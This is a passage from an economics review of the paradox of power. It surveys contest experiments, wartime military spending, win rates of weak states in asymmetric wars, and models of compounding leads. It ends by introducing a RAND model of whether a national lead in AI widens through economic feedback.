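When poorer subjects mistakenly hold back at m = 1, they lose little, and the gap still narrows a great deal. Their mistake works against the paradox, which makes its appearance there more convincing. At m = 4 the same mistake triples the richer side's lead and so helps to produce the reversal that the model predicts. With a starting lead of 2 to 1 and m = 4, the model predicts that the gap will narrow slightly, to 1.9 to 1, but if the poorer side holds back only a tenth of its resources, the gap widens to 2.8 to 1. A widening gap at m = 4 is therefore weaker evidence for the model than a narrowing one at m = 1.

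People can choose an extreme when its advantage is plain. Abbink describes a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton in which only one player's output could be seized. That player first chose how much to put into fortification, and the attacker saw this choice before responding. Carter and Anderton set the effectiveness of attack at three levels. Theory predicted no attack at one level, an attack with everything the attacker had at another, and a mixture of attack and production at the third. Attackers made the best possible reply 86% of the time. Subjects in the 1998 experiment had to guess what their partners would do, which may explain some of their caution.

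### Bigger budgets

The model predicts that a richer contender will put a smaller fraction of its resources into fighting, not that wealth will make it less eager to win. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, a working paper from Appalachian State University, tested for such an effect by removing production. Players competed in fixed groups of three for 25 rounds, with a prize of 180 tokens. Their chances of winning were proportional to their bids (m = 1), and they kept any tokens they did not bid. The equilibrium bid is 40 tokens for any budget above that.

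| Budget per round | Average bid | Average bid as a share of budget | Equilibrium bid as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 52% | 44% |
| 180 | 70 | 39% | 22% |
| 540 | 46 | 8% | 7% |

Doubling the smallest budget from 90 to 180 tokens raised bids by half, but tripling it again to 540 brought them back down. The budget limit may explain part of the increase, since about one in eight bids at the lowest budget was for the full 90 tokens, and some of those players would presumably have bid more if they could. Baik and his co-authors suggest that bids fell at the largest budget because winning matters less to people who already have more. They tested this by giving another group 180 tokens plus a fixed payment that they could not bid. This group bid less than players who had only the 180 tokens, and about as much as players with 540.

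If this carried over to a contest between unequals, a very rich side would fight less than the basic model predicts, which would strengthen the paradox. A moderately rich side might fight more than predicted. But everyone in a session had the same budget, so the experiment didn't directly test who gains when a rich player faces a poor one.

A wealth effect is also odd at these stakes. A token was worth 3 pence, so the gap between the middle and the largest budget was £10.80. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, cite Matthew Rabin's argument that people should be close to risk-neutral over sums this small, because anyone noticeably cautious about them would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones. Baik's players may have been reacting to how rich they felt inside the experiment. It is unclear whether a finance ministry would react in a similar way.

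### Overspending, and who can afford it

Players in the budget experiment bid more than the equilibrium amount at all three budgets, though the excess was not statistically significant at the largest budget. Overbidding is the usual finding when people compete for a fixed prize. Subjects in the 1998 experiment, however, underspent.

Clarke and Sopher's experiment counts against the idea that production explains the difference because subjects who see the pool shrinking have a reason to stop. Their subjects also produced what they fought over. Each pair had ten units between them, split 5 and 5 in some sessions and 7 and 3 in others. Units they did not put into "defense" went into a joint fund, to which the experimenters added one more unit. The two then bargained over the fund, and if neither would give way, a random draw awarded all of it to one of them, with odds that depended on how much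 each had put into defence. Most subjects overspent on defence. They then compromised more often than the theory predicted, sometimes when fighting would have earned them more. Clarke and Sopher find signs of both risk aversion and generosity in this.

They used a lottery, whereas Durham's subjects received shares. Someone who stands to lose everything may well buy more protection than someone who stands to lose a few percentage points, but that is a conjecture. Abbink mentions another explanation for overspending in contests, by Herrmann and Orzen, that some people pay out of spite to see a rival lose.

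Which side overspends matters to the paradox, because a poorer side already spending everything it has cannot respond. If one side has 150 units and the other has 50, and m = 1, each should spend 50 and end with 50. If the richer side spends 70 instead, it ends with 47 and its rival with 33. The richer side gives up 3 units to reduce the poorer side's income by 17, which might seem worthwhile to a player who cares about coming out ahead. The strong form of the paradox relies on the richer side not thinking this way.

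Clarke and Sopher used two contest rules, one based on the ratio of spending and one on the difference. If we leave out the bargaining and solve only for the contest, the choice of rule determines whether the poorer side should catch up in the 7-and-3 split. Under the ratio rule with m = 1, both sides should spend 3 units and expect equal incomes. Under the difference rule, the richer side should spend 4 and the poorer side 3, which gives the richer side a 73% chance of the fund and widens its lead from 2.3:1 to 2.7:1.

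Clarke and Sopher also report a 2016 experiment by Juan Lacomba and co-authors that compared a difference rule with an all-pay auction, in which whoever spends more is certain to win. The auction is the limiting case of infinite m. Inequality between subjects rose under the auction and fell under the difference rule. Although the experiment used a different formula, this result agrees with the 1998 finding that the poorer side does well only when conflict is not too decisive.

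### Playing the same opponent again

In the 1998 experiment, fixed partners fought a little less but seldom stopped. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, suspected that the design gave them no way to stop, because subjects had to split a common pool even if neither spent anything on fighting. In their own version, both players kept their output if neither armed. If either did, they fought, and the winner decided how much of the loser's output to take. Two further versions let the loser destroy some or all of that output, in one case after learning how much the winner meant to take and in the other before.

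Each subject played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against the same one. With equal endowments, players who care only about money would in equilibrium spend half on fighting in every round, even against a fixed opponent, because the number of rounds is known. Subjects with a fixed opponent spent considerably less than that. Some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after a costly start. For that to happen, one player first had to disarm while the other was still armed, or win and then decline to take the loser's output.

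This result is more hopeful than the one from 1998, and the difference in design plausibly explains why. It should not be extended to very unequal pairs, because Lacomba's players started out equal, which made peace better for both. A very poor player, like the side with 20 units against 160, gets more from fighting than from such a peace and has little reason to make the first gesture.

Winnings in these earlier games did not strengthen a player for the next round. In *Ruling the roost* (2024), groups of six competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. When the rules allowed patronage, winning made further wins more likely, and the top player took almost half of the chickens while the bottom player took 2%. Without patronage, winning made later wins less likely, and the top player took 20% while the bottom player took 13%. Even with patronage, inequality stayed below what the theory predicted.

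### What students can show

Most subjects in this literature are students playing for modest sums; Baik's earned £13.41 on average for about an hour. The model applies to anyone who faces these incentives, so students are a fair test of it, and their lack of command experience is not the most serious objection to these experiments.

The experiments can't test whether the incentives match those in real conflicts, because the experimenter supplies the common pool, the formula and the value of m. When subjects respond much as predicted, this shows that ordinary people can follow the reasoning behind the paradox, but not whether a border war has an m of 1 or 4, or how much of a country's output an enemy could really take. Results also become less regular when the experimenter supplies less structure. Abbink describes sessions run by Powell and Wilson in which six players could arm and attack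 at any moment, as in a video game. The groups kept anywhere from 14% to 71% of what they could have earned.

### What belligerents spend

Governments publish military budgets, so researchers can compare the prediction about effort with real wars. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put Ukraine's military spending in 2024 at $64.7 billion, or 34% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the largest share of any country. Russia spent an estimated $149 billion, or 7.1% of its GDP. These figures imply that Russia's economy was about 11 times the size of Ukraine's, but its military spending was only 2.3 times as large.

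Set beside the model's predictions for a lead of 11 to 1, they look like this:

| | Poorer side's share spent on fighting | Richer side's share | Ratio of spending | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia, 2024 | 34% | 7% | 2.3 to 1 | Unknown |
| Model, m = 1 | 100% | 22% | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Model, m = 4 | 100% | 18% | 2.0 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Both countries spent about a third of what the model predicts at m = 1, which is unsurprising because they had to feed their people and much of each country's output was never within the other's reach. The ratio of their spending is very close to the prediction at both values of m, because the richer side's best force changes little as conflict becomes more decisive. The same budgets therefore fit a war that shrinks Russia's lead to 2.5 to 1 and a war that stretches it to 17 to 1. Military spending can support the claim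 that the poorer side fights harder, but it can't show that fighting harder benefits that side.

The gap in wealth between Ukraine and Russia can't by itself explain the wartime rise in Ukraine's military spending, because the gap existed before the rise. In 2021, the year before the full-scale invasion, the two countries were already in conflict over Crimea and the Donbas. SIPRI estimated that Ukraine, the poorer side, spent 3.2% of GDP on its military that year, while Russia spent 4.1%. Ukraine's share rose about tenfold when its survival came into question.

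Foreign aid further complicates the comparison. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. It estimated that Ukraine received at least $35 billion of such aid in 2023, which together with Ukraine's own spending came to about 91% of what Russia spent. Financial aid also paid for pensions and salaries, so Ukraine could spend its own taxes on the army. A country without such aid could not have kept up a burden of 34% for long. The weaker side was therefore partly a coalition that was richer than Russia but committed only a very small share of its income.

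The Vietnam War suggests that a country's effort also depends on what is at stake. Stephen Daggett's 2010 report for the US Congressional Research Service, *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, estimated that the war cost the United States 2.3% of GDP in 1968, its most expensive year. The Second World War had cost it about 36% in 1945. The United States was far richer than North Vietnam and much richer than Japan, yet the share of GDP it spent was about fifteen times larger in the Second World War. Relative wealth alone cannot explain that difference. North Vietnam's effort is harder to measure because it left no comparable accounts and the Soviet Union and China supplied much of its heavy equipment.

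Changes in the weather provide better evidence on the mechanism because people can't control them. Baik and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Edward Miguel and co-authors, which found that in sub-Saharan Africa a fall in income caused by poor rainfall made conflict more likely. This fits the idea that people fight more when they have less to gain from producing. But the study compares the same places in good and bad years, and doesn't show that the poorer of two opponents catches up.

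### How often weak states win

The outcome of the war is a closer test of the paradox than the budget. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist, counted in 2001, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, the results of 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. The strong side won 71% of them. Its record got steadily worse:

| Period | Won by the strong side | Won by the weak side |
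|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 20% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% | 55% |

If the winner of each conflict took everything in dispute, the weak sides would on average have received 29% of it, and an advantage of 10 to 1 or more would have shrunk to 2.4 to 1. For cases near the 10-to-1 cut-off, this supports the paradox much less strongly than it appears to, because Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. A side with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers counts as ten times as powerful, so the starting advantage in those cases is only about 3.2 to 1. Many of his cases, however, were far more lopsided.

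Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by the two sides' strategies rather than their shares of resources. He classed each side's strategy as direct (seeking battle) or indirect (guerrilla war, for example, or attacks on civilians). The strong side won 76% of the conflicts in which both sides used the same approach, while the weak side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. He argues that the weak won more often after 1950 because more of them refused to fight the kind of war that the strong were prepared for, which in Hirshleifer's model amounts to finding a contest with a lower m.

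Those groups did not pick their strategies at random, though. A guerrilla war needs a sympathetic population, rough country or a sanctuary across the border, and a movement that has these might have done well anyway. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study of 286 insurgencies since 1800, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson also found that states had become much less likely to win, but they attributed this to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War. Soldiers who live in vehicles and depend less on the local population learn less from it about who the insurgents are. The two explanations could both be true, and neither requires the weak side to have devoted a larger share of its income to the war.

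Counting wins raises a further difficulty, because most victories by weak sides in the later period consisted of getting a stronger power to leave. North Vietnam gained South Vietnam but no part of American output, and the United States remained as far ahead in income as before the war. The strong side's home economy was never part of the common pool in such wars, which is also why the strong side cared less about the outcome. Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that these wars are total for the weak side and limited for the strong one, so political will gives out first in the stronger country. His argument would predict the same victories even if the two sides were equally rich.

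### The wars that weak states avoid

Like the civil war data, these counts leave out disputes in which the weaker side gave in. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours of being invaded in April 1940. That June, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet ultimatums without fighting and lost their independence.

Leaving out the weak states that give in without fighting can greatly distort the results. Suppose a hundred weak states face demands from much stronger ones. Sixty judge resistance hopeless and give in, while the other forty fight and win 29% of the time. Only about 12 of the hundred escape the demand, so an analyst who looked only at wars would conclude that weak states succeed more than twice as often as they do. If weak states began to fight only when their chances were better, their win rate would rise even though nothing about war had changed.

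Strong states also choose which wars to fight, but the direction of the resulting bias is harder to guess. They may attack only when victory looks easy, which would inflate their success rate, or enter minor wars that they do not much care about losing.

### The Second World War

The largest war, World War II, fits the paradox worst. According to figures in Mark Harrison's 1998 collection *The Economics of World War II*, Germany devoted about 70% of its national income to the war in 1943, compared with 42% for the United States. Japan, whose economy was roughly an eighth the size of the American one, reached 76% in 1944. The poorer side put a larger share of its income into fighting, as the model predicts, but was completely defeated. The Allies' combined output was about twice as large as the Axis's in 1942 and about three times as large by 1944.

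The eastern front is harder to interpret. After the German advance of 1941, the Soviet economy was smaller than the German one, and in 1942 both countries put a little over 60% of national income into the war. The Soviet Union won, with help from American supplies and from allies who tied down German forces elsewhere. This was a victory for a weak state or a contribution to a strong coalition's victory, depending on whether the Allies are counted as one side.

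The highest estimate of m from battles, 3.42, comes from this war, which gives some support to the idea that industrial war was decisive enough to reverse the paradox. With a lead of 3 to 1, the model gives the richer side about a 75% chance of taking everything if m is 3.42 and a 50% chance if m is 1, so a single Allied victory, however total, barely helps to distinguish between the two values.

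## When winnings pay for the next conflict

The Allied victory in 1945 ended the war and also determined what each side could bring to the next one. Hirshleifer's 1991 model covers only a single division of income, so it can't show whether a gain made in one conflict lasts. The simplest extension uses each round's income as the next round's resources and lets both sides choose again, considering only the current round.

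### Repeating the one-round model

Under this rule, three starting leads develop as follows:

| After round | m = 1, starting at 99 to 1 | m = 4, starting at 2 to 1 | m = 4, starting at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 79 to 1 |

These figures come from feeding the one-round model's results back into it. Hirshleifer's article does not contain them.

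At m = 1, even a lead of 99 units to 1 disappears in three rounds. The richer side's income is 81, then 42, then 15, while the poorer side's is 9, then 19, then 15. After that the sides stay equal, and both incomes halve every round because half of all resources still go into fighting. Higher productivity (a larger A) could stop the decline but would not change the ratio between the two incomes.

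At m = 4, the outcome depends on how unequal the sides are at the start. One round widens any gap between about 2.2 to 1 and 235 to 1. Over repeated rounds, a lead below that range disappears, while any lead above about 2.2 to 1 moves towards 235 to 1. For example, a lead of 3 to 1 grows towards that level, and a lead of 1,000 to 1 shrinks towards it. The leader never eliminates its rival, which keeps about 0.4% of joint income.

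A lead can compound while the leader gets poorer. If the sides start with 300 and 100 units, after three rounds at m = 4 they have about 37 and 5. The leader has more than doubled its relative advantage but lost almost nine-tenths of its resources. The share of all resources lost per round shrinks as the gap widens, from 60% in the first round to about 5% when the leader has 79 times as much as its rival.

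Between these cases, at m = 3, a lead of more than 8 to 1 shrinks towards 8 to 1 but no further, while any smaller lead vanishes. Below m = 3, every lead fades, so repeating the conflict doesn't lower the threshold found for a single round.

The result depends on the poorer side being able to fight harder. In the simulation in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, contenders accumulate their winnings but all stake the same fixed fraction of what they own. If two sides with a common pool behaved this way, each round would raise the ratio between them to the power m. At m = 1.5, a lead of 2 to 1 would become 2.8 to 1, then 4.8 to 1, then 10 to 1. When both sides choose their effort, the same lead at the same m disappears in one round.

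### Fighting over the resource base

In the repeated model, the sides fight over income, and their resources change only because income replaces them. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* covers lasting conflict over the resources themselves. He used "anarchy" to mean a situation in which contenders can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contender uses the resources it holds both to support itself and to fight.

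The success formula shows when such a conflict can settle down. Let ρ be the ratio of the two sides' holdings, and let f be the ratio of the shares of their resources that they devote to fighting. If one side devotes 30% and the other 25%, f is 1.2. The ratio of their forces is then f × ρ, and the fighting divides the resources in the ratio

(f × ρ)^m

Holdings stop changing when this equals ρ, which gives

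ρ = f^(m/(1 − m))

With f = 1.2, the formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Ratio at which holdings settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 million to 1 |

The starting holdings do not appear in the formula. When m is below 1, their influence weakens each round until only the difference in effort matters. For example, if both sides devote the same share to fighting and m = 0.5, the poorer side catches up, as a lead of 16 to 1 falls to 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 1.4 to 1. But as m approaches 1, a small lasting difference in effort can produce an enormous difference in holdings. So can a small lasting difference in fighting quality, which enters the formula in the same way.

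When m is above 1, holdings move away from the point of balance. If m = 1.5 and both sides devote the same share to fighting, a 10% lead grows to about 2 to 1 after five rounds and 240 to 1 after ten.

This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that anarchy can last only if decisiveness (m) is low enough for returns to fighting to diminish strongly. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken 2006) puts the limit in Hirshleifer's model at m = 1. Leads in resources therefore compound at a much lower m than leads in income, which need an m above 3. In the income model, fighting harder shrinks a shared pool, and a poor side loses only its small share of that reduction. When the sides fight over the resource base, each keeps what it produces on its own holdings, so a poor side bears the full loss of production from its fighting and has no special reason to fight harder.

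*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* adds a second requirement, that incomes stay above the minimum a contender needs to survive. Incomes can fall below that minimum before m reaches 1. Suppose two equally skilled sides each choose the share of their resources to spend on fighting that gives them the most output once holdings have settled. Each side then spends a share of m/(2 − m), which is a third at m = 0.5 and 82% at m = 0.9. If survival requires a quarter of what a side could produce in peace, anarchy breaks down at an m of about 0.86.

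Hirshleifer described how anarchy can give way either to hierarchy or some other organised system, or to what he called amorphy, a formless scramble in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea. A lead cannot compound under amorphy because nobody has lasting holdings to build on.

Hausken reaches the opposite conclusion about stability by dropping the assumption that each side acts as one decision-maker. The groups in his model consist of individuals who face a collective action problem, because each bears the burden of fighting while the whole group shares the gains. Production and fighting then coexist stably even when m is above 1 and individuals need a high income to survive. High decisiveness makes this balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can survive, but the balance doesn't end abruptly. The threshold of 1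 therefore applies best to a contender that can direct its members' efforts, such as a disciplined army, and less well to a loose coalition.

*Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, November 2026) presents a physics-style model in which leads compound without a threshold. In the main version, agents meet at random in pairs, and the poorer one always loses resources to the richer one. The amount transferred depends on each agent's resources raised to a power α, and an agent with nothing left drops out. Inequality grows at any positive α, and α determines only how fast. Resources concentrate gradually when α is below 1, but when it is above 1, a vanishing fraction of the agents holds everything within a finite time.

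The result differs from Hirshleifer's because being ahead always brings a net gain in Bartolucci and Bauermann's model. Under the ratio formula, a richer side can get the larger share of the winnings and its lead can still shrink. At m = 0.5, for example, a side with two-thirds of the force gets only 59% of the winnings. The agents in Bartolucci and Bauermann's model also do not choose how hard to compete, but that does not explain the difference. Bartolucci and Bauermann illustrate their result with American farms, whose number has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century while total farmland stayed roughly constant. The pattern fits, but farms also merge because machinery lets one family work more land, not because they win contests against smaller neighbours.

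### When the sides look ahead

None of these contenders plans for the next round, but planning can change the result near a tipping point. Suppose m = 4 and the sides start with 200 and 100 units. If the richer side cares only about the current round, it puts 117 units into fighting, receives 54 and ends with a lead of 1.9 to 1, which later rounds erase. If it puts in 125 instead, it receives 53, but its lead rises to 2.4 to 1. That is past the tipping point, so the lead then grows by itself. The richer side gives up one unit of income and gains a permanent advantage, and the poorer side can't respond because it has already committed all its resources.

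Looking ahead can also make the weaker side give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. It can arise even between contenders who start out identical. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 in a best-of-three series, with m = 1 in each battle and each player paying for its own effort. If they reach one win each, both spend 25 on the deciding battle and have an even chance of winning the prize, so each expects a net gain of 25 from that point.

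After the first battle, the leader therefore has 75 at stake, the difference between winning the prize (100) and returning to a tied series (worth 25). The trailing player has 25 at stake, the difference between a tied series and nothing. Effort in such a contest is proportional to what a player has at stake, so the leader spends about 14 and the trailing player about 5. The leader wins the second battle 75% of the time and the whole series 87.5% of the time. If both had kept matching each other's effort, the leader would have had only a 75% chance of winning the series.

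The side that is behind in the series fights less, because falling behind lowers what the next battle is worth to it. This reverses the central pattern of the paradox. The lead compounds even though m is only 1, because the first result still counts in every later battle.

In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study how long early results keep their influence. They compare contest rules by how much of the prize's value the players use up in effort. In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a fixed number of battles ahead. Even when that number is very large, a trailing player eventually becomes discouraged with many battles still to go, and the leader's chance of winning each further battle approaches certainty. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that in a tug-of-war, as in best-of-three and similar series, only the number of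 wins matters, not their order. An early win therefore keeps counting until the contest ends, a property they call long memory.

The order of victories matters if a player has to win several battles in a row. A single defeat wipes out a long run of victories, so the side that is behind always has a reason to continue. The same happens in a tug-of-war that might return to the start after any battle. Deng and colleagues call this property transient dominance, meaning that the leader still wants to finish the contest but always has a good chance of losing its lead. They prove that in long contests, players together spend almost the full value of the prize if the contest has this property, and only then.

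Deng and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can work this way, because a change in the environment may make an established lead irrelevant. They model this as an "iterated incumbency contest". They apply their theorem but don't measure any industry, so the model doesn't show how often new technology overturns a leader in practice.

### The advantage of already being in power

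A victory can also give the winner something that helps in the next fight. A government controls the army and the police, and anyone who overthrows it gets them. The standard result for a single contest is that fighting is most intense between equals. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, argue that the incumbent's advantage overturns this result because each side is also fighting for its position in later struggles, so fighting may become more intense as the sides become less equal.

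A simple version, which is not Mehlum and Moene's own, shows how this happens. Two sides fight every period for a government that yields 100 to the winner. The incumbent's fighting quality is a multiple of the challenger's, m = 1, and each side values the next period at 90% of the current one. Each side then spends the following amount:

| Incumbent's fighting quality relative to the challenger's | Effort if there is only one contest | Effort if contests continue |
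|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 22 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 35 |
| 9 | 9 | 32 |

In a single contest, a fourfold advantage reduces effort because the outcome is less uncertain. In a continuing conflict, it also makes holding office worth much more than the immediate 100, and this effect is the stronger of the two, so total effort rises. If the advantage grows large enough, fighting declines again.

In this version, the edge makes a lead last but does not make it compound. An incumbent with a fourfold edge wins 80% of its contests, so on average it holds power for four more periods before it loses. Whoever replaces it gets the same edge. After five contests, the original incumbent has only a 54% chance of being in power. For leads to compound, the edge would have to grow with each victory, as it might if a government used each term to weaken the courts or disarm its opponents.

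A war can also end the sequence of contests. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023), two states with overlapping claims to a resource first arm and then choose between war and a settlement. War prevents trade and may be destructive, but the winner does not need to arm again. A settlement preserves trade, but the two sides must renegotiate it every period and keep arming to support their claims.

This gives patient states a reason to fight. Suppose that the resource yields 100 a period, and that under a settlement two equal states each receive 50 and spend 25 on arms, which leaves each with 25. A state that wins a war gets the whole 100 and spends nothing on arms in later periods, so an even chance of victory is worth 50 a period. If we leave out trade, war has the higher average payoff unless it destroys more than half of the resource. After the war, the winner's advantage is permanent because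 no opponent remains to erode it. This can happen at any value of m.

### Power as a stock

Some advantages, such as an army, a network of supporters or a lobbying operation, build up slowly and decay without upkeep. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea in their theory of the narrow corridor, which concerns the balance between a state and its society. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) describes their model as a contest in which elites and everyone else invest in power over time. In the model, the difference between their stocks of power determines who is likely to win, building power quickly costs disproportionately more, and a side with little power faces an extra cost.

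When the two sides' stocks of power are close, a small gain in power shifts the odds a great deal, so both sides keep building and neither gets ahead. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. The corridor is the set of starting points from which this effect leads to balance. Outside it, the gap is so wide that investing is no longer worthwhile for the weaker side, so its power decays and the stronger side dominates. In this model, a dominant state ends up with less power than it would have had inside the corridor, because nobody pushes it to build more.

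In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, the lead compounds because adding power costs less for those who already have it. The difference formula alone does not widen the gap between two sides. A small addition to either side's power raises that side's chance of winning, p, at the same rate, λ × p × (1 − p), where λ is the parameter called k earlier. If both sides also faced the same costs, they would invest equally, and the gap would stay constant until one of them ran out of power or reached a limit.

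Papazyan extends the model to any number of contenders. With three or more, the stronger of any two always has more to gain from additional power, so it invests more even without a cost advantage. For example, if three contenders have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning, p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for the first, 0.21 for the second and 0.16 for the third.

In this model, a society eventually reaches one of three stable arrangements: equality, in which everyone has the same power; dictatorship, in which one contender has all the power; or oligarchy, in which a few contenders share power equally and the rest have none. An oligarchy forms when several contenders are close to one another in power but well ahead of everyone else. They push each other to become more powerful, as in the corridor, and leave the others behind.

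Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful contenders becomes unstable once there are too many of them. If N contenders are equal, each has a chance of 1/N, and more power raises that chance at the rate λ(N − 1)/N². This rate falls as N grows. Equality is stable only while the rate exceeds the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. In one of Papazyan's numerical examples, λ is 4 and that cost is 0.3. Twelve contenders can stay equal because the rate is 0.306, but with thirteen it drops to 0.284 and each would let some of its power decay. With the same values and a hundred contenders, a dictatorship and an oligarchy of up to ten are both stable.

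More decisive conflict (a higher λ) has two opposite effects here. Doubling λ to 8 raises the largest stable group of equals from 12 to 25, because a contender who falls slightly behind loses more and so has a stronger reason to keep up. But in an already unequal society, a higher λ gives those ahead more reason to pull away, and power concentrates faster.

Papazyan concludes that the present concentration of power in many large countries will not correct itself. Two features of the model make this less certain. First, N is the number of separate contenders, not citizens, and a contender can represent a whole class, party or ethnic group. A country of 300 million people that competes in five blocs has an N of 5, and five equal contenders are comfortably stable in the example. Second, the model's conditions also permit an equality in which nobody has any power, and this can survive in a large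 society if the first unit of power costs more than it is worth. A constitution might create this situation by making private armies very expensive to start.

The contenders in the model are also short-sighted, since each generation cares only about its own rewards. Papazyan notes that if they were extremely patient, equality at full power would become the only stable outcome. Everyone would accept a temporary sacrifice to build power because the benefit would last indefinitely. Foresight would thus encourage weaker contenders to build power, whereas in a best-of-three series it discourages the side that is behind. A trailing player can run out of time in a series, but can always catch up in Papazyan's contest because it continues.

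In Papazyan's model, the winner consumes the prize, and only the stock of power carries over to the next conflict. Papazyan points out that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winners also gained power from their victories and losers lost some.

### Societies that live by conquest

Winnings carry over to the next conflict when the prize is land, as in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* (Levine and Modica, 2012). In this model, societies occupy plots of land and may disrupt one another's plots by conquest or other means. A society's strength is its free resources, the output left after it has fed its people, given them enough incentive to work, and met other claims such as transfers and elite consumption.

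Neither the most populous society nor the one with the highest income per head has the most free resources. Suppose that a territory with z inhabitants produces 20√z units of food and each person needs one unit to survive:

| Population | Total output | Output per head | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0 |

The society of 400 produces the most but can't spare anyone to fight. The society of 25 has the highest standard of living but is too small to field a large force. Levine and Modica expect societies like the middle one to prevail, such as a society that limits its population by requiring people to own property before they marry.

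The paradox of power relies on a poor side being able to put most or all of its resources into fighting, but Levine and Modica's poorest society has to spend everything on food. A contender can therefore be poor in two ways. It may have few resources in total but a surplus above its subsistence needs, which it can commit to fighting, or it may have a large total but no surplus, so it can't fight harder however much it would gain.

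Leads compound in this model because conquered land supplies more free resources for the next conquest. Levine and Modica also assume a kind of tipping point, in which a tiny invading society has a negligible chance of disrupting an established one but an appreciable chance once it is of comparable size. They prove that, over the long run, the kind of society in place most of the time will be the strongest of those that are willing to expand and whose members have no individual reason to change their behaviour. Willingness to expand matters mainly for defence, because a strong society that never tries to recover lost land will gradually lose all its land to raiders, even if the raiders build nothing lasting.

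Levine and Modica say their strongest assumption is that a single number measures strength. This assumption suits conquest by armies that meet in open battle. It fits less well with guerrilla wars in which a state with far greater resources could take territory but not hold it, because holding land may require different resources from taking it.

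## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades through economic feedback

A lead can also grow or fade without any fighting. A country that is ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could widen its lead by using its AI to develop better AI and its extra income to buy more computer chips. Its rivals could narrow that lead by copying its technology. Researchers disagree about which effect would be stronger once developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can.

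*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from RAND, models this question in detail. A decisive economic advantage exists when economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma adapts the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Sytsma's version concerns only income and leaves open whether the leader could turn it into military or political power.

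### The gaps in the RAND model

Sytsma compares a leading and a following bloc in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy to run it). Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any head start has passed, the gaps in technology (Δx), deployment (Δz) and hardware (Δh) change each year as follows:

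change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = λh × Δh + μ × Δy

Here Δy is the gap in income. The term with τ applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. In that case, Δh also replaces Δz in the top line, because a bloc learns only from AI it can run. The symbols are Sytsma's, and λ and ρ have different meanings than in earlier models.

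| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology gap grows (+) or fades (−) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
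| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Output of a unit of AI labour relative to human labour | 1 to 16 |

Because the gaps are logarithms, the equations raise ratios to a power, much as a round of conflict does when both sides stake a fixed fraction of what they own. If the technology gap depends only on itself and λx is −0.14, the equations raise the technology ratio to the power 0.87 each year, and a lead of 4 to 1 falls to 2 to 1 in five years. If λx is instead 0.1, the power is 1.11, and a lead of 2 to 1 grows to 4 to 1 after seven years and 16 to 1 after fourteen.

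### When a lead feeds on itself

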